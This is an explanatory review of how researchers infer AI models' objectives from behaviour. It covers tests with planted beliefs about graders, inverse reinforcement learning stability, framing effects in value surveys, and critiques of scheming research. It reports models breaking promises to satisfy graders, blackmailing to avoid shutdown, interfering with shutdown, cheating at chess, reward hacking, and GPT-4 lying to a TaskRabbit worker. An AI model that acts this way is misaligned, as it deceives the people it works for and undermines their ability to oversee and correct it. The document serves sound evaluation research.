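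They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over training when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others.

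A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
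| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 for the late one. An observer who saw only the models that believed the grader rewards honesty would have wrongly concluded that the late checkpoint was more honest, because it broke 9% of its promises and the early one broke 24%. The other condition suggests that much of the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to these beliefs than the early one in a second test, which gave the models a reason to falsify reports.

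The method also detected a change in two models that Redwood Research had trained separately and that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This is useful evidence because the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned.

The experiment assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs, and that the model remembers those beliefs while it works. If a model shows no difference, the documents may not have instilled the beliefs. More capable models might recognise that the beliefs were planted. The results for o3 also come from a single training run, so other ways of training might not produce the same trend.

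Even if all the assumptions hold, the experiment can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system may follow the grader because it wants approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other goal, and that the behaviour looks the same under oversight in either case. The experiment can distinguish both from a system that does what its developers want, or from one with fixed habits that don't depend on beliefs about the grader. An honest test could in principle separate the reward-seeker from the schemer, but only if the reward-seeker trusts the offer.

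### Training on the test

An intervention can stop working if developers train against it. Redwood Research gives the example of developers who retrain every system that accepts the offer in an honest test. The result may be a system that no longer wants reward, a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust the offer, or an influence-seeker. All three refuse the offer, so developers can't use the test to tell them apart.

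Experiments at Anthropic show how much a model's test score can differ from its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also reasoned about ethics and its own values, the rate fell to about 3%. The right action was the same in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning accounted for much of the difference.

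Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the misbehaviour rate on the original tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas with ethical reasoning. The model trained on the conversations also did better on an older version of the audits. Based on the original test scores alone, the two models would have seemed equally well-behaved.

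Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Its training included dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways.

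None of these results identifies the models' motives. A model that does well on the test and badly on the audits may have learned a narrow rule for dramatic dilemmas, with no plan to deceive. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in safety training, which left the model to act as AI characters do in the stories it was trained on. Their experiments support this explanation, since training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

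Using audits in this way assumes that they cover the situations where a system would do harm, and Kutasov and colleagues say theirs might miss some. It also assumes that developers haven't trained the system to pass the audits. According to Redwood Research, keeping the audit questions out of the training data isn't enough to ensure this. If developers keep changing the training until the audit results look good, the system may only get better at avoiding notice.

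## Stability: how errors in observed behaviour change the inferred objective

Even if only one objective fits an agent's behaviour, observers never know that behaviour exactly. The action frequencies in a finite sample rarely match the agent's true probabilities, and an observer may also be slightly wrong about how the agent discounts future rewards or what its actions lead to. Hadamard's third condition requires that small enough errors in the data change the inferred objective only slightly.

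### Rare acts and near-indifference

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the gap in value between actions a and b is the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) divided by β:

Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/β) ln(π(a) / π(b)).

Suppose β is 1 and a language model deletes a user's files in one of 10,000 outputs. The log-odds of deletion are ln(1/9,999), or −9.21. With two deletions they would be −8.52, so a single output changes the inferred reward gap by 0.69. With no deletions the log-odds are minus infinity, and no finite reward fits. But if a model does something in 5,000 of the 10,000 outputs, one more case changes the log-odds by only 0.0004. The effects differ because the slope of the log-odds, 1/(p(1 − p)) for an act of probability p, is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 10,000 at p = 0.0001.

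Chance alone easily produces such differences. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains no deletions 37% of the time, one deletion 37% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. An observer who sees no deletions can still set an upper limit on the rate. A rate above about 3 in 10,000 would produce at least one deletion in 95% of samples, so the log-odds are probably below −8.1. The observer can't set a lower limit, because rates of one in a million (log-odds of −13.8) and one in a billion (−20.7) would both almost certainly produce no deletions.

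Models of human preferences have the same weakness. Developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Boltzmann formula to pairs of options. If people prefer A to B 99.9% of the time and C to B 99.9% of the time, the model predicts an even split between A and C. If the first figure is really 99.99%, the prediction for A over C rises to 91%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses this sensitivity and confirms it in language models trained on preference data. It suggests comparing three or more options at a time to reduce the problem. It also describes a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences accurately and being robust to errors in them.

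Close choices cause a different problem. Suppose a model picks A over B in 505 of 1,000 samples. The estimated log-odds of picking A are 0.02 with a standard error of 0.063, so the observer can't tell which option the model prefers. If the true rate is 50.5%, B will come out ahead in about 36% of sets of 1,000 samples. The observer would need about 40,000 samples for an observed rate of 50.5% to be two standard errors above 50%. The observer knows that the gap is small, but not its sign. Whether getting the sign wrong is a large error depends on how we measure the distance between objectives.

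### Measuring the distance between objectives

The ordinary distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. On this measure, rewards of 0.001 for A and −0.001 for B are only about 0.003 away from the same rewards swapped, although the swap makes the agent prefer B to A. Rewards of 1 for A and −1 for B are about 1,400 away from rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, although both reward functions rank every policy in the same order.

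Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoids both problems. The name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version works as follows:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution over successor states, take the smallest, c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its size ‖c(R)‖ to get s(R), which removes differences of scale. If c(R) is zero, leave it as it is.
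3. The distance is half the ordinary distance between the results, d(R₁, R₂) = ½‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

This is the scale from 0 to 1 that Skalse and Abate used for changes of environment. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The reward functions of the agents with rewards of ±0.001 are therefore at a distance of 1.

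The distance also limits how much harm a wrong inference can do. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because the inferred reward function R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. If the true reward function is R₁ and J₁(π) is the expected discounted total that π earns under it, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst possible loss. So a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

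Different errors matter under STARC distance. If an agent chooses repeatedly among three actions with rewards of 0, −1 and −9.21, raising the last reward to −8.52, as one extra deletion did above, moves the reward function by only 0.004. Mistaking the order of two close options also has little effect when the agent has strong preferences about something else. If the rewards are 0.02, 0 and −5, swapping the first two moves the reward function by less than 0.004. On this scale, uncertainty about the sign of a reward difference is a serious error only if the agent is nearly indifferent between all its options.

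### How close policies can hide opposite objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask when small errors about behaviour can lead to large errors about objectives. Let f be the behavioural model the observer assumes, g the one the agent follows, and d a distance between reward functions. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, so that any reward function that fits the agent's behaviour under f is within ε of the true one. They also require that f never assigns the same policy to reward functions more than ε apart, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

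Their theorem 2 covers every g that stays close to f. Write D for the distance between policies. For f to be ε-robust to all such models with D(f(R), g(R)) ≤ δ for every R, it is necessary and sufficient that

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies D(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ.

Reward functions that are far apart must therefore lead to policies that are far apart. If two distant reward functions lead to policies within δ of each other, an agent could swap those two policies and otherwise follow f. An observer who assumed f would then infer the wrong objective in both cases. This condition is stricter than Hadamard's, because a single δ has to work for all reward functions, whereas Hadamard's δ may depend on the data.

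Theorem 3 shows that standard models fail the condition. Suppose that d is the STARC distance, f is continuous, and policies with nearly equal probabilities count as close under D. Suppose also that the admissible reward functions include all those of some fixed size, ‖R‖ = c. Then f fails the condition for every ε < 1 and every δ > 0. However accurately the observer measures behaviour, two reward functions with opposite rankings can lead to policies too similar to tell apart.

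The proof starts with rewards like the ±0.001 above. With β = 1, one agent picks A 50.05% of the time and the other picks it 49.95% of the time, and shrinking the rewards brings these figures as close together as we like. Requiring a minimum reward size doesn't prevent this, because adding 10 to every reward changes no comparison in a task that never ends. The rewards become 10.001 and 9.999 for one agent and the reverse for the other, so both reward functions are large in the ordinary sense, but both agents are still almost indifferent. For the general case, Skalse and Abate use potential shaping to increase the rewards to the required size.

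### Excluding almost indifferent agents

Shaping can increase ‖R‖ without changing any preference, so a lower bound on ‖R‖ doesn't exclude almost indifferent agents. A lower bound on ‖c(R)‖ does, because c(R) is R with shaping and redistribution removed. For a Boltzmann-rational agent in a finite environment, bounding ‖c(R)‖ both below and above restores stability if the observer knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

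Let K be the set of reduced reward functions c(R) whose size is at least m and at most M, where m is above zero. Suppose that the condition in theorem 2 failed on K for some ε > 0, whatever δ the observer chose. The following argument leads to a contradiction:

1. For every n, K would contain two reward functions Rₙ and R′ₙ that are more than ε apart but have policies within 1/n of each other.
2. K is a closed and bounded set in a space with finitely many dimensions, which makes it compact. Some of these pairs therefore converge to a pair R and R′ that also lies in K.
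3. The Boltzmann formula is continuous, so R and R′ have the same policy.
4. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, and every member of K has already lost both. So R and R′ are the same.
5. The STARC distance is continuous on K, because K doesn't contain the zero reward. R and R′ must therefore be at least ε apart, which contradicts step 4.

So for every ε there is a δ that works for all of K. This doesn't contradict theorem 3, whose set of admissible reward functions always includes the padded, almost indifferent ones. Under the same assumptions about the observer's knowledge, Hadamard's own condition fails on the STARC scale at only one policy, that of an agent that acts completely at random because it is indifferent to everything. At every other policy the agent could have, the inferred objective changes continuously with the data.

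In the longer version of their work, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the counterexample in theorem 3 lies close to the zero reward and that assumptions about the true reward function could rule it out. It is also less worrying because an agent that gains only 0.02 from getting its preferred option loses only 0.02 each time if someone always gives it the other one. This is the worst possible error under the STARC distance, which measures the loss relative to the agent's own small range. The error becomes more serious if the observer rescales everyone's rewards to the same range before adding them up, since a nearly indifferent person then counts as much as someone with much at stake.

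Compactness guarantees that δ exists, but δ may be extremely small. Suppose one agent has rewards of 0, −20 and −40 for three actions and another has 0, −40 and −20. With β = 1, both take the first action in all but about two of every billion choices, yet the STARC distance between them is 0.5. An observer would have to wait for about 500 million choices, on average, to see one exception, and would need several to learn which of the other two actions the agent dislikes more. If the limits m and M allow rewards like these, the inference is continuous but too ill-conditioned to be useful with any realistic sample.

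### Wrong discount factors and wrong environments

The other two theorems assume the observer sees the policy perfectly but is wrong about something else. Theorem 4 applies to any behavioural model f_γ whose policies don't change under potential shaping with discount factor γ, including models of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. This holds whichever discount factor the STARC comparison uses, as long as the agent's actions sometimes affect the next state.

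The workshop job, with rewards of 0 and then 20, shows how this happens. With a discount factor of 0.90, it was worth 18. Subtracting 1,000 from the second reward and adding 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 to the first gives rewards of 900 and −980, which are also worth 900 − 882 = 18. An observer who assumes 0.90 therefore can't tell the two versions apart. If the agent's discount factor is really 0.89, the original job is worth 17.8 and the new version is worth 900 − 872.2 = 27.8. Offered an immediate 20 instead, the agent would turn down the original job but take the new version. In general, if the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁ and the real one is γ₂, subtracting x from the second reward and adding γ₁x to the first changes the total by (γ₁ − γ₂)x, which here is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

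A distortion of 10 required moving 1,000 units of reward in a job whose original reward was 20. If no reward may exceed 100 in size, the observer can move at most about 111 units, and the distortion is at most 1.1. Skalse and Abate point out in the longer version of their paper that assumptions about the true reward function alone don't help, because for every true reward function some very different one fits equally well. The observer has to restrict the inferred reward functions too. If the true and inferred reward functions are both limited in size, and almost indifferent agents are excluded, the compactness argument extends to this case. The error, measured at the agent's true discount factor, then shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one.

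Theorem 5 gives the same result for transition probabilities. If a behavioural model's policies don't change under redistribution over successor states, and the observer assumes transition probabilities τ₁ when the agent's policy reflects τ₂, the model is not ε-robust for any ε < 0.5. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes it straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. If each function gives the opposite rewards for the corresponding moves to the left, both fit the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where the agent never slips, the first rewards it for going right and the second for going left.

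By Skalse and Abate's formula, orthogonal, or unrelated, reward functions are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. An error just under 0.5 is therefore large, but less drastic than they suggest when they describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal. They also prove that an error about β does not add to the STARC distance, since it changes only the size of the inferred rewards.

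Restricting rewards to the form R(s, a) can avoid theorem 5. Allowing only one kind of transition to earn a reward can avoid theorem 4, because it rules out shaping. But these restrictions help only if the agent's true reward function satisfies them.

### A worst case and a linear bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion using a different distance. They represent a person's reward function as a set of numbers θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer assumes a behavioural model π̃ and chooses the estimate θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable. The person actually follows a different model, π*, with true numbers θ*. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward by ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² and the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π*/π̃)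 over the person's actions.

Their first result is that reward inference can be unstable when actions vary continuously. For any data set and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour is within ε of the model in every state, but for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. This person also gives the observed actions the highest probability density.

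In their example, an action is a number a between 0 and 1 and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with θ near 1 prefer high numbers. An observer who sees only the action a = 1 infers that θ is near 1. But the person's θ might be near 0, and they might behave as the model predicts except for an extreme fondness for numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this person hardly ever chooses a number in it, so their behaviour differs very little from the model. The observer infers the wrong θ because the only recorded action is one of those rare choices.

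The positive result rules out such cases:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

On the left, E averages over the data sets the person might produce, and on the right it averages over the states they visit. The inequality means that the squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This result requires strong log-concavity, which the worst case lacks. As θ varies, the logarithm of the probability of every action must curve downwards at a rate of at least c > 0, under both π* and π̃. The person with a special fondness for one interval violates this condition, because that fondness appears suddenly when θ falls below a threshold.

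With plentiful, representative data, the estimate θ̃ is the value at which the assumed model comes closest to the person's behaviour. Because of the curvature, a value at distance r from θ̃ fits worse than θ̃ by at least cr²/2. The misfit at the true value θ* is the divergence between the two models, so if θ* is at distance r, cr²/2 can't exceed that divergence, which gives the bound.

Rare acts remain a problem because they make the constant c small. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with θ as the gap in value, the curvature is β²p(1 − p). With β = 1, it is 0.25 when the agent is indifferent, but only about 0.0001 when the agent chooses one option once in 10,000 times. If the observer allows gaps that large, the factor 2/c is about 20,000. Without a limit on the gap, c falls to zero and the bound no longer applies. Near-indifference, which caused the failure in theorem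 3, is harmless here because Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between parameters.

The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The weight of this action is exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)), which is the same for θ = 2 and θ = 8. Its logarithm is high at both ends of the range of θ and low in the middle, so a slight error in the observed rate could move the best fit from one end to the other.

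In their experiments, small errors in the assumed model of the person never led to large errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping on a grid, discounted too steeply or were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. They also recorded ten real people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model moved closer to a policy trained to imitate these players, the error in the inferred reward fell. These tests were fairly easy because the observer had to infer only one number within a known range, such as the position of the landing pad, which rules out shaping and redistribution.

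This also explains how Hong and colleagues can prove a linear bound for errors in the discount factor even though Skalse and Abate's theorem 4 rules out robustness. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine θ uniquely and that rewards have a known maximum size, so their observer can't move 1,000 units between steps. Even then, the bound may be too loose to help. For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of up to 3.6, which is the divergence when a person always takes an action to which the model gives a probability of 2.6%.

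### When a small change in reward flips behaviour

Instability can also occur in the forward map, from rewards to behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Changing every reward by at most η changes the optimal values Q(s, a) by at most η/(1 − γ), so the values are stable. But an optimal agent takes only actions with the highest value, so if two tie, the slightest change in reward can decide between them. If the agent had been choosing uniformly at random among k tied actions, breaking the tie in favour of one moves (k − 1)/k of the probability to that action, which is at least half.

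Xu uses this to explain abrupt changes in language models. If training rewards only correctness, short and long correct answers earn the same reward. Adding a small penalty for length makes the short answer strictly better, so an optimal model always gives it. An observer comparing models trained with and without the penalty might conclude that their objectives were very different. Real models change less abruptly, because they choose words probabilistically and developers often penalise large departures from the original model. Xu explains particular failures in language models mostly by reinterpreting other researchers' experiments, which shows only that ties in reward could be the cause.

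Rewarding an agent for acting unpredictably removes the jumps. If α is the weight on this bonus, the optimal policy takes the Boltzmann form with β = 1/α. Xu proves that changing every reward by at most η then moves at most η/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by at most 0.001 moves at most 2.5% of the probability.

But a larger α makes the agent's objective harder to infer. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than another. With α = 0.1 the agent picks the better option more than 99.99% of the time; with α = 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with α = 10 only 52.5%. An observer needs about 20 choices for a rate of 73% to be two standard errors above 50%, and about 1,600 for a rate of 52.5%.

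## How conclusions about language models change with the test

A language model's answers depend on both the model and how a tester asks the question. The wording, the order of the options and the answer format are all part of the forward map from objective to behaviour, so an observer who overlooks them may mistake their effects for the model's values.

### Small changes and changes of meaning

A change to a test is small if it shouldn't affect the answer of someone who understands the question and has a settled view. Small changes include rewording a question, swapping its options, asking for a number instead of a phrase, drawing a fresh sample of answers, and adding a sentence that only spells out what an instruction already meant. As *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues, nobody can interpret an apparent difference in values if an equivalent format would reverse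 it.

If a change to a test alters what the task means, a different answer is new data rather than noise. For example, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models could choose a compromise or a reframing of a dilemma instead of one of the two original options. The prompt included instructions to consider ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution. Without those criteria, all 12 models chose the alternatives less often, as we should expect from an agent that follows instructions.

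*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts on moral conflicts were fairly robust to surface noise but highly sensitive to the narrator's point of view. A change in point of view is hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant to the verdict, because retelling a quarrel from one side may leave the facts unchanged but can also give a reader reason to trust them less.

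### Cultural values in survey answers

Researchers often use a model's answers to opinion surveys to infer which culture's values it shares. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this practice on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 survey questions, varying only whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with an option's number or its text. They set the models to give their most repeatable answers and averaged three runs.

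The standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than this. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model would exceed 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on 35% of the questions. A shift of that size could change which country the model seems to resemble.

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural values in hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had an effect size of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term tones, but only 0.015 for tones that differed in attitude to hierarchy. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects below 0.09. The researchers also treat changing the model's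 role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach as trivial. This is more doubtful, because a coach and a manager read a letter for different purposes.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues had the same model compare every pair of the 11 countries in that analysis, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

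They conclude that the format produced the apparent ranking. But adding a midpoint also changes what the model can express, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4o might be almost indifferent and rely on slight associations when it has to choose, or it might have a real preference and use the midpoint to avoid stating it. The forced answers could still predict what it would do when there is no neutral option, such as when allocating a single rescue team, but they don't show that it would volunteer the same ranking.

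### Replications on newer models

In a follow-up on twelve models, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated the effects of sampling and wording. They used ten questions from international values surveys, such as how important God is and whether abortion is justifiable. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, and gave ten further samples under one fixed prompt. For each model and question they computed

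noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_sampling + σ_wording) / σ_models,

where each σ is a standard deviation and σ_models measures how far the models' average answers differ from one another. Above 1, a single run of the test can't reliably tell a model from the average of the group. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations with enough answers, and the highest was 5.56. Larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

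These ratios describe single runs. If the 30 prompts are a fair sample of possible wordings, averaging over them reduces the effect of wording by a factor of about five (√30). Some conclusions also held despite the noise. On a standard map of world cultures, all ten models with complete answers fell in the self-expression half under the neutral tone. Their exact positions were less stable. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

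Counting every changed answer can make a model seem less stable than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. But its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes must have been small.

Tests that ask for decisions may depend less on wording than questionnaires do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of each prompt, while decisions about concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%. But results that are stable within each format can still differ between formats. *STONIC* (2026) presents 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations as statements to endorse, options to choose between and open questions, and keeps the resulting value profiles separate. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report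 a median rank correlation of 0.04 between a standard questionnaire and free-text answers for the 14 configurations that allowed the comparison.

Didenko and colleagues found more stability when they compared models with one another. They gave 224 scenarios to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored how often each chose the more secular or emancipative option. The average score was 0.57 when the model had to act for someone and 0.80 when it judged another person's behaviour. The two scores mean different things, since one can tolerate a choice without making it for someone else. Yet the models' rankings agreed across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved a long way. On one scale, gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th.

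The study did not vary the wording, and its main run kept the options in a fixed order. The secular or emancipative option appeared second in 91.5% of the scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and language, and its high rank would look like evidence of a stable value.

### Why models resisted shutdown

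The motive that researchers infer can also depend on the instructions. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sometimes interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them finishing a set of maths problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade's researchers concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate. Self-preservation is one possible motive, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority.

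The DeepMind team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials per condition. They counted anything other than immediate compliance, including attempts to save work, as a failure, so their failure rates are not rates of sabotage.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Added statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
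| The same, plus a warning that the model will be erased and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three conditions. These conditions help to separate the motives. A model that wants to survive has as much reason to resist after the task as during it, and more if it expects to be erased, whereas a model that wants to finish the maths has no reason to resist once it has finished. The results therefore favour the second motive, though the DeepMind team accept that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain. They also found signs that Gemini suspected it was being tested, which weakens the evidence from the threat of erasure.

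The added statement about priority settles a conflict between two of the instructions, so it does more than reword them. The rise from 84% to 100% is therefore new data, and it shows that the original behaviour fitted at least two motives, which is a failure of uniqueness.

The dispute also showed that results can depend on how instructions are worded. Palisade wrote its own clarified instructions and found that some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own version of the test, they worked less well than DeepMind's, although both sets were meant to tell the model that shutdown came first. A researcher who had tried only one set could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether clear instructions solve the problem.

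A critic replied in the comments that the explanation missed the main point. The critic argued that a capable system will notice that staying on helps with almost any goal, and that explicit instructions may outweigh this reasoning without removing it. Developers also can't write an instruction against every harmful step that would help a system reach its goal, the critic said. A defender of the study distinguished between a system protecting one assigned task and a general tendency to preserve itself, learned in training. Protecting the task is enough to explain the results, so the defender no longer counted them as evidence of the general tendency. The critic rejected the distinction because a system that thinks further ahead could apply the same reasoning to many more tasks.

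The two sides disagree mainly about future systems, and these trials can't settle that disagreement. For the models tested, there is weak evidence of a survival drive but good evidence that conflicting instructions can make a model resist shutdown. The DeepMind team regard this as a risk of accidents. Even that risk may not be general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

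### Anecdotes about scheming

Similar problems affect research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The apes' apparent sentences impressed researchers until Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unintentionally cueing Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

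Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, omitting controls, leaving its theory vague and describing models in terms of human intentions. In one anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. In another study, models supposedly cheated at chess. The claim was well supported for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

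One suggested control keeps the structure of a test but changes the story. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between them. Many tests that give a model conflicting goals have this same form, but nobody would call the dessert case scheming. If a model departs from its instructions equally often in the dessert version and a sabotage version, the sabotage version gives no extra evidence of a hidden goal. If the rates differ, researchers still have to find out why, since the stories differ in more than their stakes.

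Summerfield and colleagues also answer the possible objection that one example is enough when the concern is the worst case. They compare this to a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out, since one wrong call isn't enough to tell whether the player cheated or made a mistake. A single well-documented case can show that a model is capable of an action, but not how often or why it would take that action.

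Another objection is that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. The reply is that the importance of a hypothesis shouldn't affect how we judge whether it is true. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out precautions. A developer can reasonably delay a release over a 5% chance of scheming without pretending that the chance is 50%.

### Checking every version of a test

If reasonable versions of a test could give different answers, researchers can run all of them. Li proposes this for social science and calls it a "multiverse sensitivity audit". The researcher lists every defensible combination of choices, repeats the analysis for each, and reports the proportion of results that are statistically significant and have the same sign. Li gives 90% as an example threshold for calling a finding stable.

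Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model prefers honesty to loyalty in a dilemma. Four wordings, two option orders and three answer formats make 24 versions. The tester collects 200 answers to each, so a preference for honesty is significant at the usual 5% level if at least 57% of the answers choose it. To keep the example simple, suppose that all four wordings give the same results:

| Answer format | Honesty listed first | Honesty listed second |
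|---|---|---|
| One letter | 70% | 60% |
| Full sentence | 70% | 60% |
| Reasoning, then an answer | 70% | 50% |

The finding fails because only 20 of the 24 versions (83%) show a significant preference for honesty, and it needed 22. In the table, the preference disappears only when the model reasons first and honesty is listed second. A tester who used only one-letter answers would have missed the failure.

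Li also recommends reporting how much the estimates vary. His volatility ratio divides their interquartile range, the spread of the middle half, by their average standard error. Here the ratio is 10 percentage points divided by 3.4, or about 3. Li treats a ratio well above 1 as a sign of instability. When each version has its own sample of answers, chance alone gives a ratio of about 1.35, which is clearly lower than 3.

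The result depends on how the tester treats option order. If the tester averages the two orders before applying the threshold, the preference for honesty is 65% in eight cases and 60% in the other four, and all 12 are significant. Averaging is a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards the first option, but it is less useful to someone who will deploy the model with honesty always listed second.

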